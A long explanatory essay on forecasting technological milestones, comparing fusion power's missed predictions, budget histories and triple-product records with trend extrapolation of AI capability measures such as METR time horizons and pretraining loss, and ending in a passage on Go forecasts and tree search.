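A fusion power plant would join the nuclei of two heavy forms of hydrogen, deuterium and tritium, and turn the energy released into electricity. It would have to heat the fuel to around 100 million degrees, turning it into a plasma (a gas of charged particles), and keep it hot and dense long enough for the nuclei to fuse. Most designs hold the plasma in magnetic fields, usually inside a ring-shaped machine called a tokamak. The main alternative uses lasers to crush a tiny capsule of fuel, which burns before it flies apart. Physicists have worked on fusion power since the early 1950s, but no one has yet built a fusion power plant.

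Forecasts about "fusion" have meant at least four different milestones:

- Burning plasma: the fusion reactions supply most of the heat that keeps the fuel hot.
- Scientific gain above one: the reactions release more energy than the machine delivers to the fuel or its capsule.
- Net electricity: the whole plant produces more electricity than it uses.
- Commercial power: a plant runs reliably and sells electricity at a price people will pay.

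A scientific gain of one is far too low for a power plant. Wurzel and Hsu (2021), in *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*, estimate that a practical plant will probably need a gain of about 20 with magnets or 100 with lasers. For example, a plant might turn 40% of its heat into electricity and use two units of electricity to put one unit of heat into the plasma. At a gain of one, it gets two units of heat, one from fusion and one from the heating itself, which make only 0.8 units of electricity. It breaks even at a gain of 4. At a gain of 20, it makes 8.4 units and can sell 6.4. Lasers waste more electricity, so they need a higher gain.

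The order of the milestones also depends on the design. In a tokamak, neutrons carry away four-fifths of the fusion energy, so the plasma heats itself more than the machine does only when the gain exceeds 5. In laser fusion, most of the laser's energy never reaches the fuel, so a burn can spread through the fuel before the gain exceeds one. The National Ignition Facility (NIF), a giant laser in California, achieved this in August 2021, more than a year before its first gain above one.

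### Always thirty years away?

An old joke says that fusion is always thirty years away. Takeda, Keeley and Managi (2023), in *How Many Years Away is Fusion Energy?*, checked it against 45 articles from 1986 to 2022 that say how long fusion will take. They fitted a curve to the estimates for a first plant that sends power to the grid. Adding each wait to its year gives the date that people were expecting:

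| Year | Estimated wait | Expected date |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 19.3 years | 2011 |
| 2002 | 28.3 years | 2030 |
| 2012 | 27.8 years | 2040 |
| 2022 | 17.8 years | 2040 |

Takeda and colleagues conclude that the joke is wrong, "technically speaking", and that progress is accelerating. There are too few data to support those conclusions. Only 23 of the statements concern a first plant, and only one of those is from before 2000, a 1989 remark that fusion was 10 or 20 years away. The figure of 19.3 years for 1992 depends heavily on that remark. Extended in both directions, the same curve puts fusion zero years away in both about 1981 and about 2031.

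Several of the statements just repeat the joke, such as "Fusion has been 50 years away since I was a boy", but Takeda and colleagues count these as the writer's own estimate. They also treat a 2020 statement that a burning plasma was due in 2035 at the earliest as a 15-year forecast of a first power plant, although a burning plasma needn't produce any electricity.

Simple averages are more reliable than the curve. The average wait was 28.5 years in the six statements made in the 2000s about a first plant, and 18.8 years in the eleven made from 2020 to 2022. So people probably became more optimistic, though some of the later statements report private companies' targets. But the wait fell by about ten years while nearly 17 years passed, so the expected date still slipped from about 2033 to about 2040.

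### The triple product

A more direct measure of progress is the triple product, which is the plasma's density multiplied by its temperature and its energy confinement time (roughly how long the plasma holds its heat). Physicists give the temperature in kiloelectronvolts (keV), and 1 keV is about 12 million degrees. At about 20 keV, a tokamak needs a triple product of around 10^21 keV·s/m³ to reach a gain of one.

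Wurzel and Hsu compiled the published results in 2021. Their update, Wurzel and Hsu (2025), in *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*, includes these tokamak records:

| Year | Machine | Triple product (keV·s/m³) | Increase over the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1969 | T-3 (Soviet Union) | 2.0 × 10^16 | |
| 1978 | Alcator A (US) | 2.4 × 10^19 | 1,200 times |
| 1984 | Alcator C (US) | 1.2 × 10^20 | 5 times |
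| 1991 | JET (Europe) | 6.1 × 10^20 | 5 times |
| 1995 | TFTR (US) | 7.9 × 10^20 | 1.3 times |

No tokamak has beaten the TFTR record since. The record stopped rising when governments stopped building new, larger machines. TFTR and JET both date from the energy crisis of the mid-1970s, and the United States never built a successor to TFTR. But progress had already slowed by then, so defenders of fusion are only partly right when they say, as they often do, that it was rapid until the large machines stopped coming. The record rose 1,200-fold in the nine years to 1978 and only 33-fold in the next seventeen, even though the later machines were much larger.

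Trend extrapolation would have failed badly here. From 1969 to 1984, the record doubled about every 14 months. At that rate, it would have reached 7.4 × 10^21, the level projected for the international tokamak ITER, around 1991. ITER is now scheduled to reach that level in 2039.

Fusion experiments can improve even when the highest triple product achieved does not. In 2021 and 2023, JET's operators were trying to sustain long pulses and prepare for ITER. They set records by producing 59 and then 69 megajoules of fusion energy in single pulses, although the triple product was lower than in 1991.

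Passing the usual threshold doesn't guarantee a gain of one, either. The American experiment MagLIF has exceeded 10^21, higher than any tokamak has reached, but its plasma was much too cool at only 2.6 keV. Wurzel and Hsu warn that extra density can make up for a shorter confinement time, but neither density nor confinement time can make up for a low temperature.

### Budgets that never came

The usual defence of the old forecasts is that they assumed money that governments never provided. The main evidence is U.S. Energy Research and Development Administration's *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* (1976), which set out five levels of effort and said when each might lead to a demonstration reactor. The costs are totals up to the reactor's first operation, in 1978 dollars:

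| Level of effort | Demonstration reactor | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| I. Basic research only | Perhaps never | Not given |
| II. Moderate growth | Early 21st century | $16.2 billion |
| III. Aggressive | 1998 | $15.5 billion |
| IV. Accelerated | Early to mid-1990s | $14.8 billion |
| V. Maximum effective effort | Around 1990 | $20.1 billion |

Moderate growth would have cost less in total than the maximum effort, but slightly more than the aggressive and accelerated plans, because the programme would have paid running costs for more years. It would still have needed less money each year than those plans, and annual spending is what matters in a budget negotiation.

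In 1980 Congress passed a law calling for a 20-year, $20 billion programme along these lines, but the government never carried it out. For 1990, the aggressive plan needed $746 million in 1978 dollars, and even the moderate one needed $613 million. The actual budget that year was $318 million (Dean, 2004, *Historical Perspective on the United States Fusion Program*). Prices had roughly doubled since 1978, so this was worth about $160 million in 1978 dollars, or about a fifth of what the aggressive plan required.

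The 1976 dates for levels II to V were therefore never fairly tested. The plan's only forecast for a budget this low was that "a practical fusion power system might never be built", and nothing has refuted that.

The same thing happened in the 1990s. A government committee proposed a demonstration plant by 2025, assuming the budget would reach $620 million in 1996. In 1995, a presidential panel called 2025 reasonable if the money was available, according to the American Institute of Physics. The panel noted that fusion power had risen 100-million-fold in 20 years and that ignition, the point at which a plasma keeps itself hot, needed only "a rather modest further extension" of this progress. Congress then cut the budget from $365 million in 1995 to $225 million in 1997 and had TFTR shut down.

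Dean thinks that magnetic fusion would probably have reached ignition by 2004 if the government had built a machine proposed for the early 1990s. He chaired the committee behind the 1976 plan, so he was defending his own forecast. He may still be right, but a forecast that assumes enough money leaves out the chance that the money won't come. For example, if there is a 20% chance of funding and a 50% chance that the funded work finishes on time, the chance of a plant by the stated date is 10%. After 1980, forecasters had good reason to think that enough funding was unlikely.

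A chart of the triple product by year reflects both the physics and the construction of new machines. Extending the trend line assumes that governments will keep paying for larger machines at the same pace. Reading a plateau as a limit of the physics is equally misleading, because funding cuts can also cause one.

### Were funded projects on time?

Lack of money does not fully explain the delays in fusion, because a well-funded project also ran late. NIF is the best test, because the American nuclear weapons programme paid for it, and funded it much more generously than Congress funded magnetic fusion. In 2004, with the laser under construction, its builders were aiming for ignition in around 2010. NIF first achieved a gain above one on 5 December 2022, when 2.05 megajoules of laser light produced 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy.

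The earliest estimate for laser fusion was much further off. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Science Fair Series* (2026), Kim Budil, who directs the laboratory that runs NIF, recalls that the physicist John Nuckolls first predicted fusion would take about 1,000 joules of laser energy, but it took two million. Nuckolls had only a pencil and a one-dimensional simulation, and the real capsules were much harder to compress evenly, so no amount of funding would have made his figure correct.

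ITER, under construction in France, should produce 500 megawatts of fusion power from 50 megawatts of heating, but it will not generate electricity. Its partners spent the 1990s designing it without agreeing to build it, mostly for financial reasons, and the schedule kept slipping after construction began. Takeda and colleagues counted ITER's burning plasma, then due in 2035, as a power plant. The project revised its schedule in 2024, and MindLounge's *Why there's a fusion 'breakthrough' every year, but still no power plant* (2026) gives the new dates as 2034 for the start of research and 2039 for operation with deuterium and tritium.

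Some of the physics was also unknown. In 1982, researchers discovered that a plasma suddenly holds its heat much better once it is heated with enough power, but for decades they couldn't reliably predict how much power that takes. *Physicists Finally Solve a 40-Year-Old Mystery About Fusion Plasma* (Lee, 2026) reports that a Swiss group has only now published a model that can do this.

### Fusion in late 2026

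NIF is still the only machine to have achieved a scientific gain above one, which it had done 11 times by June 2026. Its best shot, on 7 April 2025, produced 8.6 megajoules of fusion energy from 2.08 megajoules of laser energy, a gain of 4.13. Since then the laser's optics have sustained more damage, and Brunton (2026), in *National Ignition Facility Update*, reports a temporary limit on the laser's energy, so the lack of a newer record is weak evidence about the physics.

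NIF is much further from net electricity. Its lasers drew about 300 megajoules from the grid for the 2022 shot, and even the record output is about 3% of that. If a plant with lasers this inefficient turned 40% of its heat into electricity, it would need a gain of about 365 to break even. It would also have to fire about ten times a second, whereas NIF needs a long preparation for each shot.

Among the private projects, Commonwealth Fusion Systems seems closest to a gain above one using magnetic confinement. Its tokamak, SPARC, was originally due to start in 2025, but MindLounge now reports a target of 2027 for the first plasma. The company raised another $1 billion in July (Proctor, 2026, *Commonwealth Fusion Systems Raises Another $1 Billion*). Shankland (2026) presents the company's own case in *Why CFS is confident we’ll demonstrate net fusion energy*. SPARC's designers aim for a gain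 above 10, which leaves a wide margin for reaching one. Outside physicists had mainly doubted that the company could build the powerful superconducting magnets, but a large prototype worked in 2021 and the company has since tested 13 production magnets.

Other companies are at earlier stages. General Fusion announced in October that it had heated a plasma to 1.1 keV, about a tenth of what a reactor needs, and it plans a first plant for around 2035. Pacific Fusion broke ground on a research campus in New Mexico in August, according to the US nuclear weapons agency (NNSA, 2026).

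### Physics, money or engineering?

In the 1950s and 1960s, American, British and Soviet teams built many fusion machines, but the plasma kept escaping faster than they had hoped. Their failure to demonstrate fusion power was evidence that they did not yet understand the necessary physics, and it rightly made people doubt that fusion was near. The doubts eased when the Soviet tokamak results came out in the late 1960s.

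From the late 1990s, the absence of a magnetic fusion machine with a gain above one was mostly evidence of insufficient funding. Nobody had built a tokamak large enough to be likely to reach that gain, so there would have been no demonstration whether or not the physics worked. The likelihood ratio for the physics was therefore close to one. Laplace's rule would count each of these years as another failed attempt, even though hardly anyone was attempting a gain above one with magnets.

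However, the lack of a working reactor was very strong evidence about when fusion power would arrive. A power plant can't open before somebody builds a machine that can sustain the reaction, such machines take many years to build, and a large one is almost impossible to hide. Limited budgets may excuse the physicists for missing their predicted dates, but a forecaster in 2000 could still be nearly certain that there would be no fusion plant by 2010, without knowing whether physics or money was to blame.

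NIF's failures between about 2010 and 2022 were different, because the laser existed and its operators were trying to reach ignition. Those failures showed that physicists didn't yet know how to make a capsule burn properly, not that the laser was too weak. Between the first success and the record shot, energy output nearly tripled while laser energy rose by less than 2%. IFPILM's *Igniting the future* attributes the gain to better capsules, better-shaped laser pulses and more even compression. This resembles the elicitation gap in AI testing, where a system's early scores reflect how well people know how to use it.

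The remaining obstacles are mostly engineering. No machine has run for months at a time, made its own tritium or produced net electricity, and neither ITER nor SPARC will do all three. A commercial plant before 2030 is therefore very unlikely, even if SPARC succeeds at once. SPARC's lack of a result means little until it runs. If it then operates at full strength for a few years without reaching a gain of one, that will be strong evidence of a problem with the physics, because its design leaves so much margin.

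## Carrying a trend forward to a date

Extending the early trend in fusion's triple product would have given dates decades too early. Anyone who forecasts a capability from a trend relies on four premises:

1. Some quantity has grown steadily.
2. The causes of its growth will continue.
3. The quantity measures what the capability needs.
4. The capability appears when the quantity reaches a known threshold.

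The second premise failed in fusion, partly because governments stopped paying for larger machines. All four premises are in dispute for the best-known trend in AI, METR's time horizon, which forecasters use to estimate when AI will be able to do the work of programmers and AI researchers.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR pays skilled professionals to attempt software tasks and takes the average time of those who succeed as each task's length. A model then tries each task six times, and METR fits a curve that gives its chance of success at each task length. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* stresses that the horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the model works. Models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

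| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | about 1 hour 50 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The horizon has since grown faster. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025.

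The latest values are very uncertain because METR has few tasks long enough to challenge the newest models. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. Only 19 of the tasks would take a person more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of those at least once. When METR added Anthropic's Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that any value above 16 hours was unreliable. In November it published an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update's full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

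### Is the growth really steady?

Whether a trend looks straight on a chart depends on the scale. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that no measure of AI capability has equal intervals, unlike the Celsius scale, on which each degree is the same amount of heating. For example, Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that in METR's data, tasks that take a person two minutes are nearly as hard for AI systems as tasks that take half an hour. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

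But a forecaster who wants a date doesn't need equal intervals, only a line that keeps predicting when the next models will reach the next values. Models had left the easy stretch by early 2025, and the doubling time then got shorter. The doubling time is also more robust than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, while a systematic error in the human times could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) tentatively suggests that the 80% horizons should be about 20% higher.

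The doubling time could still be biased if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, because their times would make those tasks look shorter than they are for an ordinary professional. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for this without more data.

### Will the causes continue?

Developers train a model in two main stages. In pretraining it learns to predict a huge amount of text, and in reinforcement learning it practises tasks and gets rewards for succeeding. Developers greatly expanded reinforcement learning in 2024 and 2025. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* argues that the faster growth plausibly came from reinforcement learning catching up with pretraining in scale. Once it has caught up, the extra growth should stop, having brought the long-term trend forward by less than a year.

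Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* offers some support for the first half of this argument. Three of its four measures of progress sped up at about the time developers expanded reinforcement learning. The fourth showed no acceleration. It allows models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers had not focused their training on that kind of test.

The second half has held up less well so far. A reader of an essay by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research predicted that progress would level off by the end of 2025, because pretraining had stopped producing gains and its replacements seemed close to stopping too. Two months into 2026, the longest measured horizon had more than doubled. The trend has continued through a change of cause before. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's pretraining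 improved very little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so nearly all of the progress in that time came from later training, before pretraining began to improve again.

This is a reason to expect new causes to replace old ones, but not a strong one, because it rests on a single substitution. A forecaster is safer asking what each cause depends on. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with combinations of the data and methods available in each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the same is true of large models, a forecaster should pay more attention to whether developers can keep improving their data than to new model designs.

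### Test tasks and real work

METR's tasks are self-contained and a computer can score them, whereas most jobs involve other people, background knowledge and goals that are hard to check. In March 2026, METR found that software maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written changes that passed the automatic tests, according to its *Notes*. Its November update included tasks that call for judgment. Models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

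A forecast can still be useful when there is a gap between tests and real work. In METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), horizons differed greatly between fields, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs, but grew at similar exponential rates. If the horizon on real work is a constant fraction of the measured one, the capability arrives later than the measured trend implies, by a fixed delay.

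The delay may be long. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from a general index of AI capability with figures that OpenAI and Google published about work inside their companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, which would take 20 months if each took four months and almost three years if each took seven. Naam also reports that the gap at OpenAI widened between June and October. If it keeps widening, the delay isn't fixed, which seriously weakens the third premise.

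### Do abilities appear suddenly?

Even with a good measure, forecasters get no warning if an ability is absent up to some level and then suddenly appears. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. In multi-digit arithmetic, for example, scores stayed close to zero over a wide range of model sizes and then rose steeply.

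Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, that the scoring often creates the jump. Suppose an answer has ten digits and counts only if all ten are right. A model that gets each digit right with probability *p*, independently of the others, gets the whole answer right with probability *p*^10:

| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of getting all ten right |
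|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 98% | 82% |

When a test gives no partial credit, a skill can improve steadily while the score stays near zero and then rises sharply. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored arithmetic answers with partial credit, the curves became much smoother. More than 92% of the emergent abilities they examined in one large collection of tests had appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gives partial credit.

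Gradual improvement beneath an all-or-nothing score helps forecasters less than it seems to. One false step invalidates a proof, so the all-or-nothing score may be the one that matters. The gradual improvement gives warning only if somebody measures it and knows how it translates into success on the whole task.

Later work suggests that some jumps are real. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small models many times from different random starting points. On some tasks, runs tended either to learn the skill or to fail, with few results in between. The proportion of runs that learned it changed gradually with model size. A company that trains one very large model can therefore see a sudden jump even if the average over many such models would have risen smoothly.

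### How the error grows

Random variation makes the date uncertain even if all four premises are true. Farmer and Lafond (2016), in *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?*, model the logarithm of a technology's cost or performance as a random walk with drift. Each year the logarithm changes by a fixed average amount, the drift, plus a random amount with standard deviation σ.

Suppose a forecaster estimates the drift from *m* years of data and projects it τ years ahead. The random changes along the way add up to a variance of σ²τ. The estimate of the drift is also slightly wrong, with a variance of σ²/*m*, and projecting it τ years ahead multiplies that variance by τ². The expected squared error is therefore:

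σ²(τ + τ²/*m*)

The first term is larger for short forecasts and the second for long ones. They are equal when the forecast horizon is as long as the period the data cover.

Farmer and Lafond tested the model on historical data for 53 technologies. For each past year, they made forecasts from the data just before it and compared them with what happened next. After rescaling, the errors for very different technologies followed nearly the same distribution. The errors grew somewhat faster than the simple formula implies because each year's random change tends to resemble the previous year's, so Farmer and Lafond added a correction.

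If a hypothetical capability needs three more doublings of a quantity that doubles twice a year, its projected date is 1.5 years away. If σ is half a doubling and the forecaster has six years of data, the expected squared error is 0.25 × (1.5 + 1.5²/6), or 0.47. The typical error is the square root of that, 0.68 doublings, or about four months at this rate.

Now suppose the forecaster's estimate of the threshold could be off by three doublings, which would move the date by a year and a half. With these numbers, random variation in the trend wouldn't cause a typical error that large until the forecast reached twelve years ahead. For a forecast of the next few years, finding out where the threshold is would therefore be much more useful than collecting more data about the slope.

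### Nobody knows the threshold

Forecasts of when AI will take over AI research depend on which task length is chosen as the threshold. Cotra suggests that agents that can consistently complete 80-hour tasks might be able to make progress on projects of any size, because people already divide long projects into shorter tasks. She thinks this probably won't work fully, since someone who doesn't understand the whole project tends to divide it badly. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* suggests that full automation of engineering may require AI that can reliably complete tasks lasting a year, or about 2,000 hours. Going from 80 to 2,000 hours takes 4.6 doublings of task length, which is about a year and a half if each doubling takes four months and 2.7 years if each takes seven.

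When OpenAI published its record of pretraining progress in November 2026, Yudkowsky said that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level. His claim may be too sweeping, but it is a fair objection to any forecast that names a single threshold.

A forecaster can instead give a range for the threshold and narrow it over time. Whenever the quantity passes a level and the capability doesn't appear, thresholds at or below that level become less probable. For example, the 50% time horizon passed eight hours in early 2026, and programmers did not become redundant. Anyone who had expected them to become redundant at eight hours should now give a higher figure or explain why employers have been slow to react.

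### Combining the trend with the missing demonstration

Suppose the projected date is still a year away and nobody has demonstrated the capability. Someone who believes the trend will continue would expect this, and so would a sceptic who thinks progress is about to stop. Both hypotheses make the observation almost certain, so the likelihood ratio is close to one and the missing demonstration gives no reason to prefer either of them.

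After the projected date, the hypotheses make different predictions. In the invented example, suppose the forecaster thinks at first that the trend is 80% likely to continue and 20% likely to stop at once, and that someone will demonstrate the capability as soon as it exists. If no demonstration comes, the probability that the trend is continuing falls as follows:

| Years from now | If the threshold is known | If the threshold is uncertain by three doublings |
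|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79% | 75% |
| 1.5 (projected date) | 67% | 71% |
| 2 | 22% | 64% |
| 3 | almost zero | 44% |
| 4 | almost zero | 20% |

If the threshold is known, a six-month delay is strong evidence against the trend. A forecaster who is uncertain about the threshold can reasonably still be undecided after a year and a half, but only because the original forecast was vague. Someone who named a precise date beforehand can't appeal to an uncertain threshold after missing it.

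A missing demonstration before the projected date does count against a third hypothesis, that progress is about to speed up. Greenblatt had seen fairly good arguments that larger training runs would cause very fast progress in 2025, perhaps reaching an eight-hour horizon by August. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. He concluded that progress was somewhat but not much faster than the historical rate, and revised his forecasts.

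### Milestones for Anthropic's forecast

Forecasters can test a forecast before its final date if they can work out what should happen earlier. In March 2025, in a blog post about its recommendations to the US government, Anthropic wrote that it expected "powerful AI", meaning systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, in late 2026 or early 2027. In the recommendations, it wrote only that such systems could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027. Redwood Research examined the forecast in late 2025 and assumed that Anthropic meant a probability of about 50%. It interpreted "powerful AI" as being able to do virtually all AI research and development without human help, and proposed to count the forecast as false if AI obviously couldn't do this by July 2027.

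Anthropic had published few intermediate predictions, so Redwood constructed some. It took *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress, and compressed its timetable so that powerful AI arrived in March 2027. The resulting milestones concern work inside an AI company:

| Date | Speed-up of research engineers | Work that AI usually completes |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 1.8 times | One day |
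| June 2026 | Almost 3 times | Two weeks |
| September 2026 | About 5 times | Many months |
| December 2026 | AI can do virtually all of the work | Virtually all research engineering |

Redwood itself expected December 2026 to look roughly like the first row, and put the probability of powerful AI by early 2027 at about 6%. Its main reason was that METR's trend in the length of tasks AI can complete would reach only 16 hours at 50% success, and three hours at 80%, by the end of 2026.

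Progress was faster than that. By May, METR had measured a model at just over three hours with 80% success, and its measurements had apparently also reached the 16-hour limit of its tasks. Redwood guessed that the horizon for work inside an AI company is about half of METR's figure. If so, AI could usually complete a day's work by about May, two months later than the first milestone. The next milestone, two weeks' work by June, was still more than three doublings away.

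The evidence on engineers' speed is similar. Anthropic reported an eightfold rise in the code its staff merge each day. In July, METR's Thomas Kwa argued that this implies AI makes individual researchers more than twice as productive, which is already above the 1.75 times that Redwood expected for December. His estimate is a lower bound, so it doesn't rule out the faster timetable.

In November, METR published the results of a behind-the-scenes visit. According to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR's main finding was that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI's contribution to research probably caused most of the increase. Mowshowitz considers this several months ahead of *AI 2027*. Redwood reads that scenario as reaching powerful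 AI in September 2027, so a lead of several months would put powerful AI close to Anthropic's date.

As of early December 2026, nobody has publicly shown AI doing virtually all of a company's research engineering, as the last milestone requires. If outsiders could see inside the companies, this would be strong evidence that the milestone hasn't been reached. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, so the probability that outsiders would detect such automation is well below one. Naam's figures from OpenAI and Google, and the models' poor results on judgment, are better reasons to doubt that the milestone has been reached.

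Redwood said in advance that it would raise its probability of powerful AI by early 2027 only to about 15% if AI met the June milestones. AI seems to have met them partly at most, which suggests a probability between 6% and 15%, though Redwood wrote this rule before anyone reported that the pace of progress had doubled. Anthropic's forecast is probably too early. But Redwood's was too cautious about 2026, and AI can already prove famous unsolved theorems, which is part of what Anthropic described.

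### Trends can break upwards

Progress can be faster than a trend predicts, as scores in protein-structure prediction showed, although people who distrust trend lines usually worry that growth will slow down. In January 2026, Cotra forecast that the longest time horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year, slightly more than the long-run trend implied, with a 60% chance that it would fall between 15 and 40 hours. By March, after the result for Opus 4.6, she expected more than 100 hours.

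Pretraining loss is a more striking example. It measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before any reinforcement learning, so lower is better. Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's loss figures in November in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, and Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed them in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The figures cover 13 models, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast, so nine months at the new rate lower it about as much as five years at the old one.

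The formula for forecast errors does not account for such a break because it holds the drift constant. Someone who estimated σ from the flat years would have expected only small errors.

The cause of the break is unclear. The LessWrong user gw argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years and then applied two years of ordinary research at once. The steep fall would then be a one-time catch-up. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve may come from how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits its sample of unseen text is small.

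A sharp fall in loss may also overstate the change in what models can do. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two broad indexes of capability show no matching break. METR tentatively suggests that this is because models differ in how well they use longer answers. Capability can also rise with little change in loss. Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) reports that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index, mostly because of reinforcement learning. Kaplan, who published Anthropic's own loss curve in December, also points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss leaves out this second stage of training.

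The next few models should help show whether gw is right. If OpenAI was only catching up, its loss should soon fall more slowly again. But Pachocki expects that AI may help produce a burst of better training methods as early as 2027, which could keep the loss falling steeply.

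## Go and protein structure: results that came sooner than specialists expected

AI reached goals in computer Go and protein structure prediction years before most specialists expected. People had measured progress in both fields for decades, so we can compare the forecasts with the evidence available at the time.

### Forecasts about Go

In July 1997, soon after IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, the astrophysicist Piet Hut said it might take a hundred years for a computer to beat humans at Go, "maybe even longer". The New York Times' *To Test a Powerful Computer, Play an Ancient Game* (1997), which quoted him, explained why Deep Blue's method would not work for Go. A player has about 35 legal moves per turn in chess and about 200 in Go, so looking four moves ahead means considering about 1.5 million positions in chess and 1.6 billion in Go. A chess program can also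 judge a position roughly by adding up the values of the pieces, but no simple count shows who is ahead in Go.

Many people concluded that a program would need something like human intuition to win. On that view, predicting when a program would win at Go meant predicting when machines would have human-like intelligence, so a hundred years did not sound absurd. Hut also pointed out that a reasonably intelligent beginner could beat every existing program after a few months of learning the game.

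Others were more hopeful. When Darren Cook asked computer Go enthusiasts for predictions that year, John Tromp, a researcher and strong amateur player, found their answers so optimistic that he offered to bet against them. He staked $1,000 that no program would beat him in a ten-game match before 2011. He won the bet in 2010 by four games to none, but lost a rematch in January 2012 by three games to one, according to *Computers are very good at the game of Go* (2012).

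Feng-Hsiung Hsu, who helped build Deep Blue, predicted in *Cracking Go* (IEEE Spectrum, 2007) that somebody could build a world-champion-level Go machine within ten years. He wanted to use the same brute-force search as in chess, with better ways of discarding bad lines of play and reusing the results of local battles. His gut feeling was that searching a trillion positions a second, 5,000 times Deep Blue's usual speed, would be enough. He noted that all the leading Go programmers belittled brute force.

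In June 2012, some 33 winners of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, were due to attend a celebration of Alan Turing's centenary. A moderator there asked the audience how long computers would take to win at Go, lowering the figure by ten years each time. Only one person raised a hand for less than ten years, and the others laughed.

This was a poor survey. Many people never raised a hand, and some may have taken "ten years" to mean "about ten years" rather than "within ten years". The computer-chess pioneer Ken Thompson had also just warned them against optimism. He recalled a championship around 1980 at which everyone else had predicted too early a date for computers to master chess. His own guess had been 2011, 14 years too late.

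In May 2014, *Wired* asked Rémi Coulom, who wrote the leading Go program Crazy Stone, when a machine would win without a handicap. "I think maybe ten years," he replied, adding that he did not like to make predictions. A reader commenting on *The Mystery of Go* (2014), a blog post that quotes the *Wired* article, asked whether anyone had tried deep neural networks with reinforcement learning. The reader doubted that this approach could match the best existing programs, but a method close to it succeeded the following year.

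The last of these forecasts comes from a Go forum. In *when do you think computers 9 dan?*, phillip1882 (2015) asked members in June 2015 when computers would reach the top rank. Of the 21 voters, three chose 2020, the earliest option, eight chose 2025 and ten chose something later. The poll closed on 3 October, two days before AlphaGo began its private match against Fan Hui, which it won 5–0. In March 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, 4–1.

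### What AlphaGo added to tree search

The programs that beat Tromp and other strong amateurs used a method called Monte Carlo tree search, which researchers first applied to Go around 2005. Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto (2014), in *Go-bot, go*, describe it as a cycle of four steps:

1. Starting from the current position, the program follows its tree of possible moves down to a position that it will assess.
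2. From there, it plays random legal moves for both sides until the game ends.
3. It adds the win or loss to the record of every position on the path, and discards the random moves.
4. It adds a new position to the tree and starts again, spending more of its time on moves that have done well so far.

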